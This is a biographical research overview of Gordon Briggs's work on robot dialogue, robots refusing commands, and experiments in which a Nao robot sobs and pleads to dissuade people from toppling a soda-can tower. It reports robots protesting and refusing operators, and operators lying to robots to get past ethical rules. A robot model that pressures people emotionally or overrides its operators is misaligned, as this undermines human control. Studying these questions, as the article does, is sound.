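# Gordon Briggs: Research on Human-Robot Dialogue at Tufts and on Human Reasoning at the US Naval Research Laboratory

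## Career, laboratories and collaborators

Gordon Briggs is a computer and cognitive scientist at the Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence (NCARAI), a branch of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington, DC. Much of his work is in human-robot interaction, the study and design of how people and robots communicate and work together. The rest is in cognitive science and includes experiments on how people count, describe and reason, and computer models of these processes. The work best known to the public is his research on when a robot should refuse a command, how it should explain the refusal, and how people react.

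A robot that shares a warehouse or a care home with people has to work from what they tell it, and people leave things out, hint, phrase orders as questions and occasionally ask for something harmful. Researchers on this problem take their accounts of requests from linguistics and the philosophy of language, and many of their test methods from psychology. Briggs began working on it as a doctoral student at Tufts University and continued parts of that work at NRL, where for some years he studied human reasoning almost entirely.

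### Doctoral work at Tufts

Briggs studied under Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, in Medford, Massachusetts. Their first joint paper listed on *Gordon Briggs*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, dates from 2011. Scheutz is a co-author of all eighteen papers on that page up to the end of 2016. According to the Tufts HRI Lab's *Our Team*, Scheutz holds a doctorate in philosophy from Vienna and a joint doctorate in cognitive science and computer science from Indiana University.

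According to Tufts University's *Research* page, the laboratory now aims to let people instruct robots in ordinary language and talk with them about how a task went. It also aims for robots to learn missing facts from people on the spot and to justify their behavior by reference to norms and ethical principles.

In 2012 the university's news site, Tufts Now, published an article about the laboratory's work. *What Would R2-D2 Do?* describes a video in which Cindy, a robot with motorized arms on a two-wheeled base, has to find a first-aid kit. The robot replies that it does not know what one looks like. A graduate student explains that it is a white box with a red cross on it, and the robot then spots the box in the otherwise empty room, takes it by the handle and turns toward the door. Evan Krause, then the laboratory's assistant director, said the robot might register that one person was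 talking and another was writing, but might not infer that the two were holding an interview.

### Directives, indirect speech acts and pragmatics

A directive is an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something, such as a command or a request. The simplest directives have the grammatical form of a command ("Deliver the package"), and a robot can match them to an action almost word for word. People often avoid that form, especially to be polite. "Could you deliver the package?" is literally a question about ability, and a robot that only answered "Yes" would miss the request. Linguists call this an indirect speech act because its intended meaning differs from its literal one.

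Pragmatics is the study of how hearers use context to work out what a speaker means. In *Getting Robots to Say No*, a *Scientific American* podcast interview with Steve Mirsky (2016), Briggs described pragmatics as a large part of his research interest. He said the same words can mean very different things depending on "conversational context, and who is speaking, and common ground". Common ground is what each speaker assumes the other already knows. In Mirsky's example of what goes wrong without this context, a man laughing at a friend's jokes says "This guy is killing me", and his robot, programmed to protect him, attacks the friend.

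A robot has to interpret indirect requests and also choose between blunt and polite wording when it asks a person for something. Tom Williams, a fellow member of the Tufts laboratory and a frequent co-author, wrote in *Toward More Natural Human-Robot Dialogue* that most robots capable of conversation at the time understood only relatively simple utterances such as commands.

### DIARC

Briggs built his systems at Tufts as additions to DIARC, the laboratory's robot control architecture, the software that links perception, language, belief, goals and action. An early paper, *DIARC* (2006), expands the name as "distributed integrated affect, reflection, cognition architecture", where "affect" refers to emotion-like states.

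DIARC is called "distributed" because each ability sits in a separate component. A software framework called ADE carries messages among the components, so researchers can add or replace one without rewriting the rest. The design also affects reliability. The 2006 paper includes crashed components and faulty hardware, along with misheard and misunderstood speech, among the failures from which a robot must recover to sustain an interaction. In *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*, Scheutz, Williams and colleagues describe the component design as the main difference between DIARC and two well-known architectures for modeling cognition, Soar and ACT-R. They add that DIARC is "open-world", meaning that the robot can cope with things nobody told it about beforehand, and that it can learn a new action or rule from a single instruction.

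The request about the package shows how the parts pass information to one another:

1. A speech recognizer turns the sound into words, and a parser turns the words into a logical expression. At this stage the expression still represents a question about the robot's ability.
2. The pragmatic rules of the language component take that expression together with the context, such as who is speaking and what role the speaker has. They yield a second expression: the speaker wants the robot to deliver the package.
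3. The belief component stores this as a statement about the speaker's wishes, alongside statements about the robot itself and about what other people believe. From the stored statements it can derive new ones, in this case that the robot now has the goal of delivering the package.
4. The goal manager looks for an action that would achieve the goal, weighs the goal against others already under way, and starts the action.
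5. The action component drives the motors and sensors. News of success or failure goes back to the belief component, and the language component can turn it into a spoken answer.

The return path in the last step is important to Briggs's work because a robot that stores the reason a goal failed or never started, in the same logical form as everything else, can report that reason when a person asks "Why not?". Briggs and Scheutz built the mechanism for refusing commands in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015) on this architecture.

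Briggs was also second author on *Novel Mechanisms for Natural Human-Robot Interactions in the DIARC Architecture*, which describes DIARC as a whole. He, Scheutz and their colleagues argued that natural interaction requires many separate capabilities, including social behavior and goal-directed thinking, and that the control architecture itself has to provide for them.

Much of this machinery consists of rules and logical statements that researchers write by hand. Large language models have since made indirect requests far easier for machines to interpret, but the question of when to comply remains. In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) compare agents built on classical architectures with agents built on language models and argue that both face the same tension between obeying readily and knowing when to refuse.

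### The dissertation

Briggs completed the PhD in 2016. The dissertation, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms ...*, was about enabling "More Natural and Socially-Appropriate" interaction between people and robots that have a task to do. Scheutz and Ariel Goldberg were the advisors, and Anselm Blumer, Remco Chang and Bertram Malle were on the committee. Malle had written a paper with Scheutz and Briggs in 2015 on how social robots might take moral considerations into account when choosing an action. Malle later developed a trust questionnaire with a colleague, and Briggs used it as one of the measures in a 2025 experiment at NRL.

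In his dissertation, Briggs aimed to develop a language system for robots that takes the social situation into account both when interpreting what people say and when replying. He started from a simple scenario and argued that a robot can behave appropriately in it only by reasoning explicitly about what the speaker literally said and meant, what the robot knows and can do, the social roles of those involved, the priority and timing of goals, and norms of morality and politeness. He judged that many language systems then in use on robots could not adjust what they said to such considerations.

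He then presents an architecture that can, and applies it to progressively more social uses of language. It first handles adverbs that modify a whole sentence, which he and Scheutz had worked on since their 2011 paper. For example, someone who says "I'm not there yet" also tells the listener that the trip is still on. The system then interprets and produces indirect requests, whose form depends on the social context. Finally, it replies to direct and indirect requests, using the phrasing that people prefer in their own conversations.

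Most of the factors in the dissertation's opening scenario reappear almost unchanged as conditions for accepting a command in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2022), so the dissertation and the work on refusal are closely related. The dissertation's abstract does not mention the experiments on robot protest that Briggs had been running with Scheutz since at least 2012. The dissertation is about what a robot needs in order to converse appropriately, and the research on how people respond to a robot that objects ran in parallel.

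*Scientific American* twice reported that Briggs had earned a "joint" doctorate in computer and cognitive science, meaning one degree in two fields, once in Mirsky's interview and once in the author's note to Briggs (2016), *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*. The Tufts record lists a single thesis, which Briggs submitted to the Department of Computer Science, with artificial intelligence as its keyword. Scheutz's second doctorate combines the same two subjects. The combination also fits Briggs's later publications at NRL, which appeared about as readily in cognitive science as in robotics.

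### The Naval Research Laboratory

By late October 2016 Briggs was a National Research Council postdoctoral fellow at NRL, according to the same author's note, and Mirsky still introduced him as a postdoc that December. The fellowship had probably ended by 2019, though the end date is not on record. The title page of *Neither the time nor the place* (Briggs, Harner and colleagues, 2019), a paper on how people reason about events caused by something not happening, lists Hillary Harner as a National Research Council postdoctoral fellow but gives only the NCARAI address for Briggs.

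NCARAI dates from 1981 and belongs to NRL's Information Technology Division, according to the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence* page. It applies artificial intelligence to problems that matter to the Navy and the country, through both basic and applied research. A companion page, *Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence*, lists its main areas as intelligent agents, human-machine teaming, machine learning and autonomous systems. The center has four sections, which often work together. One covers machine learning and mobile robots, another sensors and machine vision, and a third the interfaces between people and machines, including spoken language. The fourth, Intelligent Systems, combines cognitive science with human-robot interaction, as Briggs does, but his papers list only the center as his affiliation, not a section.

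The most recent paper to give Briggs's affiliation is a 2025 paper he wrote with Christina Wasylyshyn, which lists the NCARAI address and a civilian Navy e-mail account for each of them. The two published *Beyond Justification* in March 2026 in the companion proceedings of the main human-robot interaction conference, held in Edinburgh.

### Collaborators and publications

As a student in 2012, Briggs cited work by Paul Bello and Will Bridewell, who both later became his colleagues at NCARAI. The three published together in 2017 on the role of attention in judging how many objects are in view, and they still shared the NCARAI address on a 2023 article about the same subject. Bello also worked with Briggs, Wasylyshyn and Sangeet Khemlani on omissive causation, as when not eating lunch makes someone hungry. *Mental models and omissive causation* (Bello, Briggs and colleagues, 2018) is missing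 from the dblp list, which leans toward computer science and so understates this side of his career.

Even with that gap, the list shows when Briggs's subject changed. Scheutz co-authored four of Briggs's seven publications in 2017, at least some of which probably carried over from the doctorate. He co-authored none of the nine papers listed from 2018 to 2020, nearly all of which deal with number perception, causal reasoning or the way people describe groups of objects.

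Briggs's collaboration with Tufts resumed in 2021 with two papers on how a robot should ask about things it does not recognize. According to the ACL Anthology's *Gordon Briggs* page, the researchers for one of these papers had people play a robot in a virtual tool-sorting task and recorded the questions they asked. Krause and Scheutz from Tufts and Bello and Bridewell from NRL were among his co-authors on a 2022 paper about where a robot should look.

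Briggs again made refusal central to his work at about the same time. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, also from 2022, lists the postdoctoral fellowship among its funding sources, so some of the work must be several years older. In 2024 Briggs and four others organized a conference workshop on situations in which a robot may serve people better by disobeying. Briggs, Law and colleagues describe the workshop in *Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction*. One of the organizers, Reuth Mirsky (not the interviewer Steve Mirsky), is a computer scientist who now leads another laboratory at Tufts. Briggs's latest papers, with Wasylyshyn, measure whether people trust a robot more or less after it refuses.

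| Period | Place | Main collaborators | Selected publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2016 | Tufts, Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory | Matthias Scheutz, Tom Williams | *Facilitating Mental Modeling in Collaborative Human-Robot Interaction through Adverbial Cues* (2011); *Investigating the Effects of Robotic Displays of Protest and Distress* (2012); *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (2013); *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015) |
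| 2016–2020 | NRL | Paul Bello, Will Bridewell, Sangeet Khemlani, Christina Wasylyshyn, Hillary Harner | *A Computational Model of the Role of Attention in Subitizing and Enumeration* (2017); *Enabling robots to understand indirect speech acts in task-based interactions* (2017, with Williams and Scheutz); *Mental models and omissive causation* (2018); *Neither the time nor the place* (2019) |
| 2021–2023 | NRL, partly with Tufts | Scheutz, Williams, Felix Gervits, Matthew Marge, Andrew Lovett, Bello, Bridewell | *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021); *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2022); *Attentional Strategies and the Transition From Subitizing to Estimation in Numerosity Perception* (2023) |
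| 2024–2026 | NRL (latest stated address: 2025) | Wasylyshyn, Reuth Mirsky, Andres Rosero, Theresa Law, Kantwon Rogers | *Rebellion and Disobedience in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024); *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (2025); *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* (2025); *Beyond Justification* (2026) |

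## Systems for understanding and refusing commands

### The soda-can robot

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically. In 2012, most work in the field assumed that a machine already had a description of its situation in moral terms, for example that a soldier was surrendering, and asked how it should act. Briggs objected in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that a robot has to work out these descriptions itself, from its sensors and from what people tell it. If the descriptions are wrong, the robot can approve a wrong act even when its ethical reasoning is flawless.

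Briggs isolates this problem with a thought experiment in which the ethics are trivial. A robot in a room with towers of colored soda cans takes spoken commands from an operator. Its one rule is that knocking down a tower that does not belong to the operator is unethical, and it knows which colors belong to whom. The red tower's owner is absent. Briggs considers a series of designs for the robot, most of which fix a problem in the previous one.

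The first design, M1, correctly refuses to knock down the red tower. It also obeys simple movement commands, so the operator turns it to face the red tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the tower because it has no rule saying that this will knock the tower down. A programmer can easily add that rule, but must also account for cases where the red tower might be hidden behind another tower or a neighboring tower might topple onto it. Each new ability, such as throwing objects or repainting towers, adds more cases.

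A robot that had every necessary rule could still stall while it checked all the ways its operator might be tricking it. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out an action's relevant consequences without wasting time on irrelevant ones. Briggs noted that nobody would want a robotic weapon to stall during an enemy attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed letting an operator override a robot's ethical module after entering credentials, which the system would save for later review. Briggs thought this would also solve the stalling, though the decision would still rest with the operator, whose motives may be in doubt.

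The later designs fail because of what the operator tells them. GI-1 (for "gullible idiot") can foresee that going straight will hit the tower, but it believes everything the operator says. Dialogue systems that book airline tickets can safely do the same, since their users have no reason to lie. When the operator tells GI-1 that its sensor is broken and the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. GI-2 trusts its sensors over what the operator says, so that lie no longer works. The operator then claims that the owner gave the tower away just before the experiment. GI-2's sensors can't disprove a claim about ownership, so it knocks the tower down too.

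GI/PS-1 ("PS" stands for "paranoid skeptic") stops believing anything the operator says after an unethical order. Nobody manages to fool it, but a user who has only forgotten which tower is which also triggers this distrust, and then cannot explain the mistake because the robot no longer believes them.

Briggs concluded that a robot needs to know what its actions will cause and what the speaker believes and intends, in addition to having a correct ethical rule. Before it treats the operator as unethical, it should establish that the operator knows the rule, realizes that the command will destroy the tower, and wants it done anyway. Briggs suggested that the robot could find this out by objecting. For example, when an operator tells it to go straight, the robot points out that it would hit the red tower, and an operator who had overlooked this apologizes. He conceded that the robot would still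 have the hard problem of judging a person's honesty from that person's own answers.

### Inferring what a speaker wants

Briggs's next systems addressed part of this problem, namely how to infer a cooperative speaker's intentions. *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) combines two methods. The first uses stored rules for phrases that are conventionally used as requests, such as "Can you get me a coffee?". It is fast but covers only those phrases. The second method reasons about the plan behind an utterance, which takes more computation but can handle phrases that no rule covers.

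Take the words "Follow me". On their own they are a command to go wherever the speaker is going. In the 2013 paper, a robot that needs to reach the mailroom asks a man named Bob whether he knows where it is, and Bob replies "Follow me". The robot has already worked out several plans for reaching the mailroom, and it compares Bob's reply with them in order:

1. It checks whether the reply is the next step it expected, which here would be "yes" or "no".
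2. If not, it looks for the reply among the later steps of the same plan. "It is the second door on the right" would match such a step, and the robot could skip ahead and drive there.
3. If that fails, it searches its other plans. "Follow me" is the first step of a plan in which Bob leads the robot to the mailroom, so the robot switches to that plan and goes after him.
4. If no plan contains the reply, Bob has probably misunderstood what the robot wants, or he has a plan that the robot failed to find.

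The robot thus interprets a command as an answer to its question because of the goal it had when it asked. The method assumes that Bob has understood the robot and is trying to help. GI-1 made a similar assumption about its operator.

The system uses social roles to decide how to phrase its requests. Suppose the robot's goal is to have Bob sweep a floor, and Alice is Bob's supervisor. Under one rule, a janitor will want to sweep a floor if he believes that his supervisor wants it swept. A robot that supervises Bob can therefore ask him directly, saying "Sweep the floor" in a workplace that favors directness and "Can you sweep the floor?" in one that favors politeness. A robot that is only Bob's co-worker lacks that authority, so its planner has it say, "Alice wants the floor swept."

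Briggs and Scheutz tested the planner in simulation, with a second simulated robot standing in for Bob and giving programmed replies. They did not run the full language system. The test therefore shows that the planner can interpret an indirect answer that the rest of the system has already recognized correctly.

A robot often cannot be certain what a speaker intends. *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* (Williams, Briggs and colleagues, 2015) describes a successor system that accounts for this by giving each belief and rule a lower and an upper bound on its probability and carrying the uncertainty through to the inferred intention. In the paper's example, a man named Jim tells a search-and-rescue robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit." This could be an order to fetch one, especially if Jim thinks the robot is his subordinate, but an order is less likely if he thinks he is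 the robot's subordinate. The rules therefore refer to Jim's beliefs about rank, whatever the robot believes. If the robot cannot tell whether a statement is an instruction or a request for information, it asks which the speaker meant.

The robot also asks when it is unsure of the words themselves. Williams and colleagues considered three cases, with bounds on the sentence of 0.95 to 1.00, 0.62 to 0.96, and 0.31 to 0.81. By their formula, only the last is uncertain enough for the robot to check what Jim said.

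In 2013 it was still unclear how much robots needed to understand indirect requests. Briggs and Scheutz had pointed out that people might not use them when giving a robot orders in a work setting. Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) then found in experiments that people do tend to phrase directives to robots indirectly, especially in situations with established social conventions. Their mechanisms could handle every indirect form that came up in those experiments, along with other common forms of request. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018) found that a robot that cannot understand indirect requests does worse at its task and makes a worse impression on people.

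An indirect request also complicates the reply. If someone asks "Can you get me a coffee?" and the robot answers only that it is not permitted to serve coffee, the person still does not know whether it can. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, Briggs and Scheutz had the robot answer the literal question first and the request second, with a "but" where the two answers conflict, as in "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task."

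### The rules for refusing

A robot can understand a request perfectly well and still have good reason to turn it down. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz listed five felicity conditions, the conditions that must hold before a hearer can properly accept a directive:

1. **Knowledge:** the robot knows how to do what the speaker wants.
2. **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it, both normally and at the moment.
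3. **Goal priority and timing:** it is free to do it now.
4. **Social role and obligation:** its role obliges it to do this for this speaker.
5. **Normative permissibility:** doing it violates no norm, such as a rule of safety or ethics.

Existing robots could mostly explain a refusal only by lack of knowledge or ability, while researchers in machine ethics worked on the fifth condition separately. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a single architecture that could refuse on any of the five grounds and state which one applied. When someone speaks to the robot, their system makes four checks:

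1. **Is this a directive for the robot?** The dialogue component looks for an implied statement that the speaker wants the robot to do something.
2. **Does the robot know how to do it?** If the goal manager has no script or plan for the action, the robot replies that it does not know how.
3. **Should the robot adopt the goal?** The belief component tries to derive the goal from its rules about obligation and permission. If it cannot, the dialogue component looks up the facts responsible and builds an explanation from them.
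4. **Did the goal fail?** If the robot started the action and had to stop, it reports the stored reason. If there is no stored reason, it says only, "Sorry, I cannot do that." If nothing has failed, it says "Okay."

The third check depends on one central rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the result the speaker wants. Under the rule, the robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obligated to bring φ about and is not permitted to refrain. An order from someone with authority creates the obligation. A supervisor can oblige the robot to pursue ordinary goals, but only an administrator can oblige it to pursue goals reserved for administrators. A stranger's order creates no obligation, so the robot does not adopt the goal.

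Permission to refuse comes from a single safety principle. An action that might harm any agent counts as unsafe, and every agent may decline to do it. The robot is an agent, so the principle also covers damage to the robot. The rules permit refusing an unsafe act but don't forbid the act. The robot still refuses every unsafe command, because it adopts a goal only when refusal is not permissible.

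Under another rule, about edges, moving forward one meter might harm the robot if there is no support ahead, unless the system has recorded an exception.

### At the edge of the table

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a desk. A person with authority over the robot told it to sit down and then to stand up. It said "Okay" each time and obeyed.

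The person then tells the robot to walk forward. The robot knows how to walk, has an obligation to obey, and has no stored fact that suggests danger, so it adopts the goal. The script for walking begins with a sonar check, which finds no surface in front of the robot. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and stores that support is missing and that this caused the failure. The robot says, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." This first refusal comes from a failed action, at the fourth check, before the robot has applied its safety rule.

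The person repeats the order, and this time the robot refuses at the third check. It has now stored the belief that the support is missing, so it can derive that walking forward might harm it and is therefore unsafe. It is allowed to decline, so it does not adopt the goal or start the script. It replies, "But, it is unsafe."

The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot answers, "Okay." This promise meets the exception in the edge rule. When the person gives the order a third time, the robot can no longer infer that obeying would cause harm, and it walks forward. Neither the 2015 paper nor the fuller 2022 account by Briggs and his co-authors explains why the sonar check, which stopped the first attempt, does not stop this one.

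Ackerman's *IEEE Spectrum* article *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes two more videos that show refusals on other grounds. In one, a person orders the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. In the other, the robot refuses because the speaker does not have the right relationship to it.

These demonstrations show that a working robot can connect hearing an order, sensing a hazard, reasoning about permission and explaining a refusal. The robot also gave two different reasons for refusing the same order, and each accurately described what had stopped it. The demonstrations cannot show how often it would wrongly refuse or obey when given unfamiliar orders by people who had not designed the test. Briggs and Scheutz described the videos as a proof of concept and reported no systematic evaluation. The explanations were also less general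 than they sound, because the function that turned a failed derivation into a sentence was hand-crafted, and another function picked the wording for failed actions case by case. The robot would probably have needed new code to explain a new kind of hazard.

A more serious weakness, which Briggs had described in 2012, is that the robot accepts a promise it cannot check from the same person whose order it has just refused as unsafe. GI-2 knocked down the red tower because it accepted such a promise. In the demonstration that accompanied Briggs and Scheutz's later work on replies, the robot stopped again, but walked on once the person said, "The obstacle is not solid." Like GI-1, it accepted a person's word over its own sensors.

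A robot is sometimes right to take people at their word. One that ignored the promise would be as hard to work with as GI/PS-1, and the person in the video may well have been ready to catch it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) treats openness to correction as part of a proper refusal. The machine must give its reasons, and a person may be able to refute them. The 2015 robot meets that standard, but it cannot tell a good refutation from a bad one. Its rules cover a speaker's rank but not the speaker's honesty or competence.

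### Explaining refusals

In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2022), Briggs and colleagues returned to the five conditions and defended the two that people are most likely to dispute. They defended the social role condition by imagining a robot that follows a stranger down the street at the stranger's request, and a care-home robot that leaves the common area, where it is supposed to be available, to help one resident. In their third example, a contractor asks for one more plank and the robot rips it off the neighbor's fence. They defended the norms condition by considering an order to walk off a cliff. An objection alerts the speaker if the order is a mistake, and a refusal still protects the robot's owner if it is malicious.

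They also argued that a robot needs explicit principles so that it can cite them. A system that has only learned to imitate acceptable behavior may act well but has no stated principle to offer as a reason. They warned against leaving the wording to language models such as GPT-3, which they thought would produce plausible sentences without regard to accuracy or to their effect on listeners. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and the warning about accuracy partly reflected the models of that time.

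The paper's account of DIARC returns to the table-edge demonstration and also describes a method for choosing words that Felix Gervits had developed with Briggs and Scheutz. The system generates several possible sentences, ranks them on each of several criteria, such as politeness, and combines the rankings using weights that depend on the situation. How to set those weights remained an open question.

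Briggs and colleagues reported an online experiment with 58 participants to show that wording matters. It was based on the idea of face threat, meaning harm to a person's public self-image or freedom to act. Participants watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, taught two people the board game Battleship. After one player left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint on how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper responded with either a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

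People judged the rebuke too harsh for the hint. There was weaker evidence that they judged the question not harsh enough for the wallet. Pepper's likeability fell clearly only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. Briggs and colleagues inferred that a robot unsure how strongly to object should lean toward the milder wording, at least if it is to remain likeable.

A second experiment, with 118 participants, also varied the gender of the person making the request and the gender that the robot presented. Men liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less. Participants also found the robot too polite when it turned down a man. So the best wording depends partly on the listeners' biases, and a designer has to decide whether a robot should cater to those biases.

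The paper also cites early evidence that a robot can have a bad influence on the speaker and on bystanders when it asks for clarification of an inappropriate request without plainly rejecting it. This complicates the dialogue Briggs proposed in 2012, in which the robot talks with the operator to find out what they intend. The robot would need to make its refusal clear before asking.

None of these studies tested the 2015 refusal system. Pepper's responses were on video, and in the tower experiments that the paper cites, a hidden person controlled the robot. In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz planned to run their system on many combinations of orders and circumstances and have people rate its responses, but the 2022 paper reports no such trial.

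*When Robots Say No* (2025) provides a benchmark for tests of this kind, using learned agents and simple rule-based policies instead of DIARC. One policy obeys every order, to measure the harm that blind obedience does. Another refuses whenever the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, and a third uses a statistical model of people's ratings to decide when and how to refuse. In one scenario, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can lift it anyway, refuse and express concern about the danger, or refuse and offer to bring a dolly. People rate each response from 1 to 7 on several scales, including appropriateness, trust in the robot, and blame if something goes wrong.

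## Experiments on robot protest, and the public case for refusal

A robot that refuses a harmful order may not prevent the harm, because its operator can repeat the order, override the robot or do the job by hand. Briggs and Scheutz therefore wanted to know whether an objection would change the operator's mind. From 2012 to 2015 they published experiments on robot protest, in which a robot objects to a command through speech or behavior, whether or not it finally obeys.

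### The red tower

*Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2012) reported two experiments, with 20 and 13 participants. *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2014) added a third, with 14. All the participants were Tufts students.

Each participant read that they would test a robot that understood spoken commands. They had to get it to knock down at least one of three soda-can towers (blue, yellow and red), and the more cans fell, the better. The experimenter then left the room, supposedly to check a microphone. While the participant waited, a Nao placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and said, "Yay! I did it!" It added that it had spent a long time building the tower itself and was very proud.

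The experimenter came back, put the robot in the middle of the room and left again to control it remotely. No software decided when to object. For half of the 20 people in the first experiment, the robot knocked down any tower on command. For the other half, it protested when told to knock down the red one:

1. After the first order it said, "Look, I just built the red tower!"
2. After the second it said, "But I worked really hard on it!"
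3. After the third it said, "Please, no!", knelt with its head in its hand and made a sobbing noise.
4. After the fourth it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over, sobbing again.

Participants could stop the robot at any point and send it to another tower. If they later returned to the red tower, the robot objected at least once more before obeying.

All 10 people in the group without protest had the robot knock down the red tower, compared with 6 of 10 in the protest group. Briggs and Scheutz checked this difference with Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. Four of the 20 people spared the tower, and all four had heard the protest. If protest made no difference, those four would be a random draw from the 20. There are 4,845 ways to draw four people from 20, and in 210 of them all four come from the protest group:

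C(10, 4) / C(20, 4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

This is the one-sided result, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Briggs and Scheutz chose it because they expected protest, if it had any effect, to make people more hesitant. The two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction and gives 0.087, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. (The 2012 paper misprinted the one-sided figure as 0.4334.) The result is also fragile, since even the one-sided figure would have been 0.105 if just one of the four had insisted.

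The evidence is stronger when the next experiment is included. All 13 of its participants got the protesting robot, and eight left the red tower standing, though one of the eight never tried to knock it down and so never heard the protest. Excluding that person, 11 of the 22 people who heard a protest in the two experiments left the tower standing, compared with none of the 10 who heard no protest (two-sided p-value about 0.006). Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the comparison was not fully randomized, because the 13 took part in a separate experiment with no new control group.

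Briggs and Scheutz wrote in *Scientific American* that 12 of 23 people who observed the protests left the tower standing. That figure combines the results of these two experiments, 4 of 10 and 8 of 13. It includes the person who never heard a protest and leaves out the 14 people added in 2014.

People who heard the robot protest were also less comfortable ordering it to destroy the red tower. They rated their comfort at 5.0 on a nine-point scale, against 8.5 in the other group. They rated the robot's comprehension higher, at 7.9 against 4.1. Some tried to bargain with the robot, although their instructions listed only four kinds of command. One person offered to help rebuild the tower. Another rebuilt the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping the robot would knock over both. This trick was much like those in Briggs's 2012 argument about deception.

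### Another robot's tower, another body, another medium

In the experiment added in 2014, a second Nao watched the first one build the tower and seemed to celebrate with it. The experimenter then removed the builder, and the participant gave orders to the onlooker, which protested on the builder's behalf ("But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!"). Seven of 14 people spared the tower, which was not significantly different from the 8 of 13 who had spared it when the robot defended its own work. (The paper's results section gives 5 toppled towers for that earlier group, but its discussion gives 6.) Briggs and Scheutz inferred that the protest itself mattered more than whose tower it was.

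People were less likely to think that the onlooker was remote-controlled, although it was. Briggs and Scheutz suggested that a robot speaking up for another might seem more socially sophisticated, and that people might find it implausible for one hidden operator to run two robots.

Later in the series, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues tested whether the protesting robot needed to look human (*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, 2014). A Nao again built the tower. The robot that took the orders was either another Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot modified to be about as tall as a Nao. The red tower fell in 9 of 13 sessions with the Nao and 11 of 14 with the Create. The difference was not significant (p = 0.45), which Briggs and colleagues found encouraging because there may be good reasons to build medical or military robots that don't look human.

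However, a test this small could have detected only a very large effect. Since 11 of 14 towers fell with the Create, even a one-sided test would have reached significance only if no more than 5 of 13 had fallen with the Nao. The result is compatible with appearance making either no difference or a fairly big one.

Until then the robots had always protested aloud, so people might have been responding to the voice. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this in *When Robots Object* (2015) by comparing a speaking Nao with one whose words appeared on a laptop screen. A beep drew attention to each message, and a crying-face emoticon replaced the sobs. After the researchers discarded 11 sessions because of technical faults, each version had 21 participants. Thirteen knocked down the tower despite the spoken protest and 10 despite the written one (p = 0.536).

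Briggs and colleagues nevertheless concluded from a further statistical analysis that a spoken protest probably makes people slightly more hesitant than a written one. But more people in the study spared the tower when the protest was in writing. It is safer to conclude that a written protest can also work, and that the study was too small to show which works better.

| Robot that took the orders | Left the red tower standing | Source |
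|---|---|---|
| Nao, no protest | 0 of 10 | Briggs and Scheutz |
| Nao defending its own tower | 4 of 10 | Briggs and Scheutz |
| Nao defending its own tower, further group | 8 of 13 | Briggs and Scheutz |
| Nao defending another robot's tower | 7 of 14 | Briggs and Scheutz |
| Nao defending another robot's tower, appearance study | 4 of 13 | Briggs and colleagues |
| Create defending another robot's tower | 3 of 14 | Briggs and colleagues |
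| Nao defending its own tower aloud | 8 of 21 | Briggs and colleagues |
| Nao defending its own tower in writing | 11 of 21 | Briggs and colleagues |

Across the series, 45 of the 106 people in the protest groups, or about 42%, left the tower standing. The *Scientific American* figure of 12 in 23 is somewhat higher. None of the later experiments included a new group without protest, so the baseline for the whole series is the same 10 people.

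### Giving in or giving up

It is less clear why people stopped. Briggs and Scheutz had expected the people who spared the tower to be those who felt most uncomfortable or who believed the robot had a mind of its own. But people who spared the tower and people who knocked it down felt about equally uncomfortable. In the 13-person group, people who insisted were more likely to believe that someone was controlling the robot remotely, but the later experiments did not reproduce this. The researchers tested many questionnaire items on small groups, so one isolated result could easily be due to chance.

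In the appearance study, seven people spared the tower, and six explained why. Five mentioned guilt or the robot's distress. The sixth wrote, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower." Nobody had told the participants that a fourth order would work, so after two or three refusals they could reasonably conclude that the robot could not obey.

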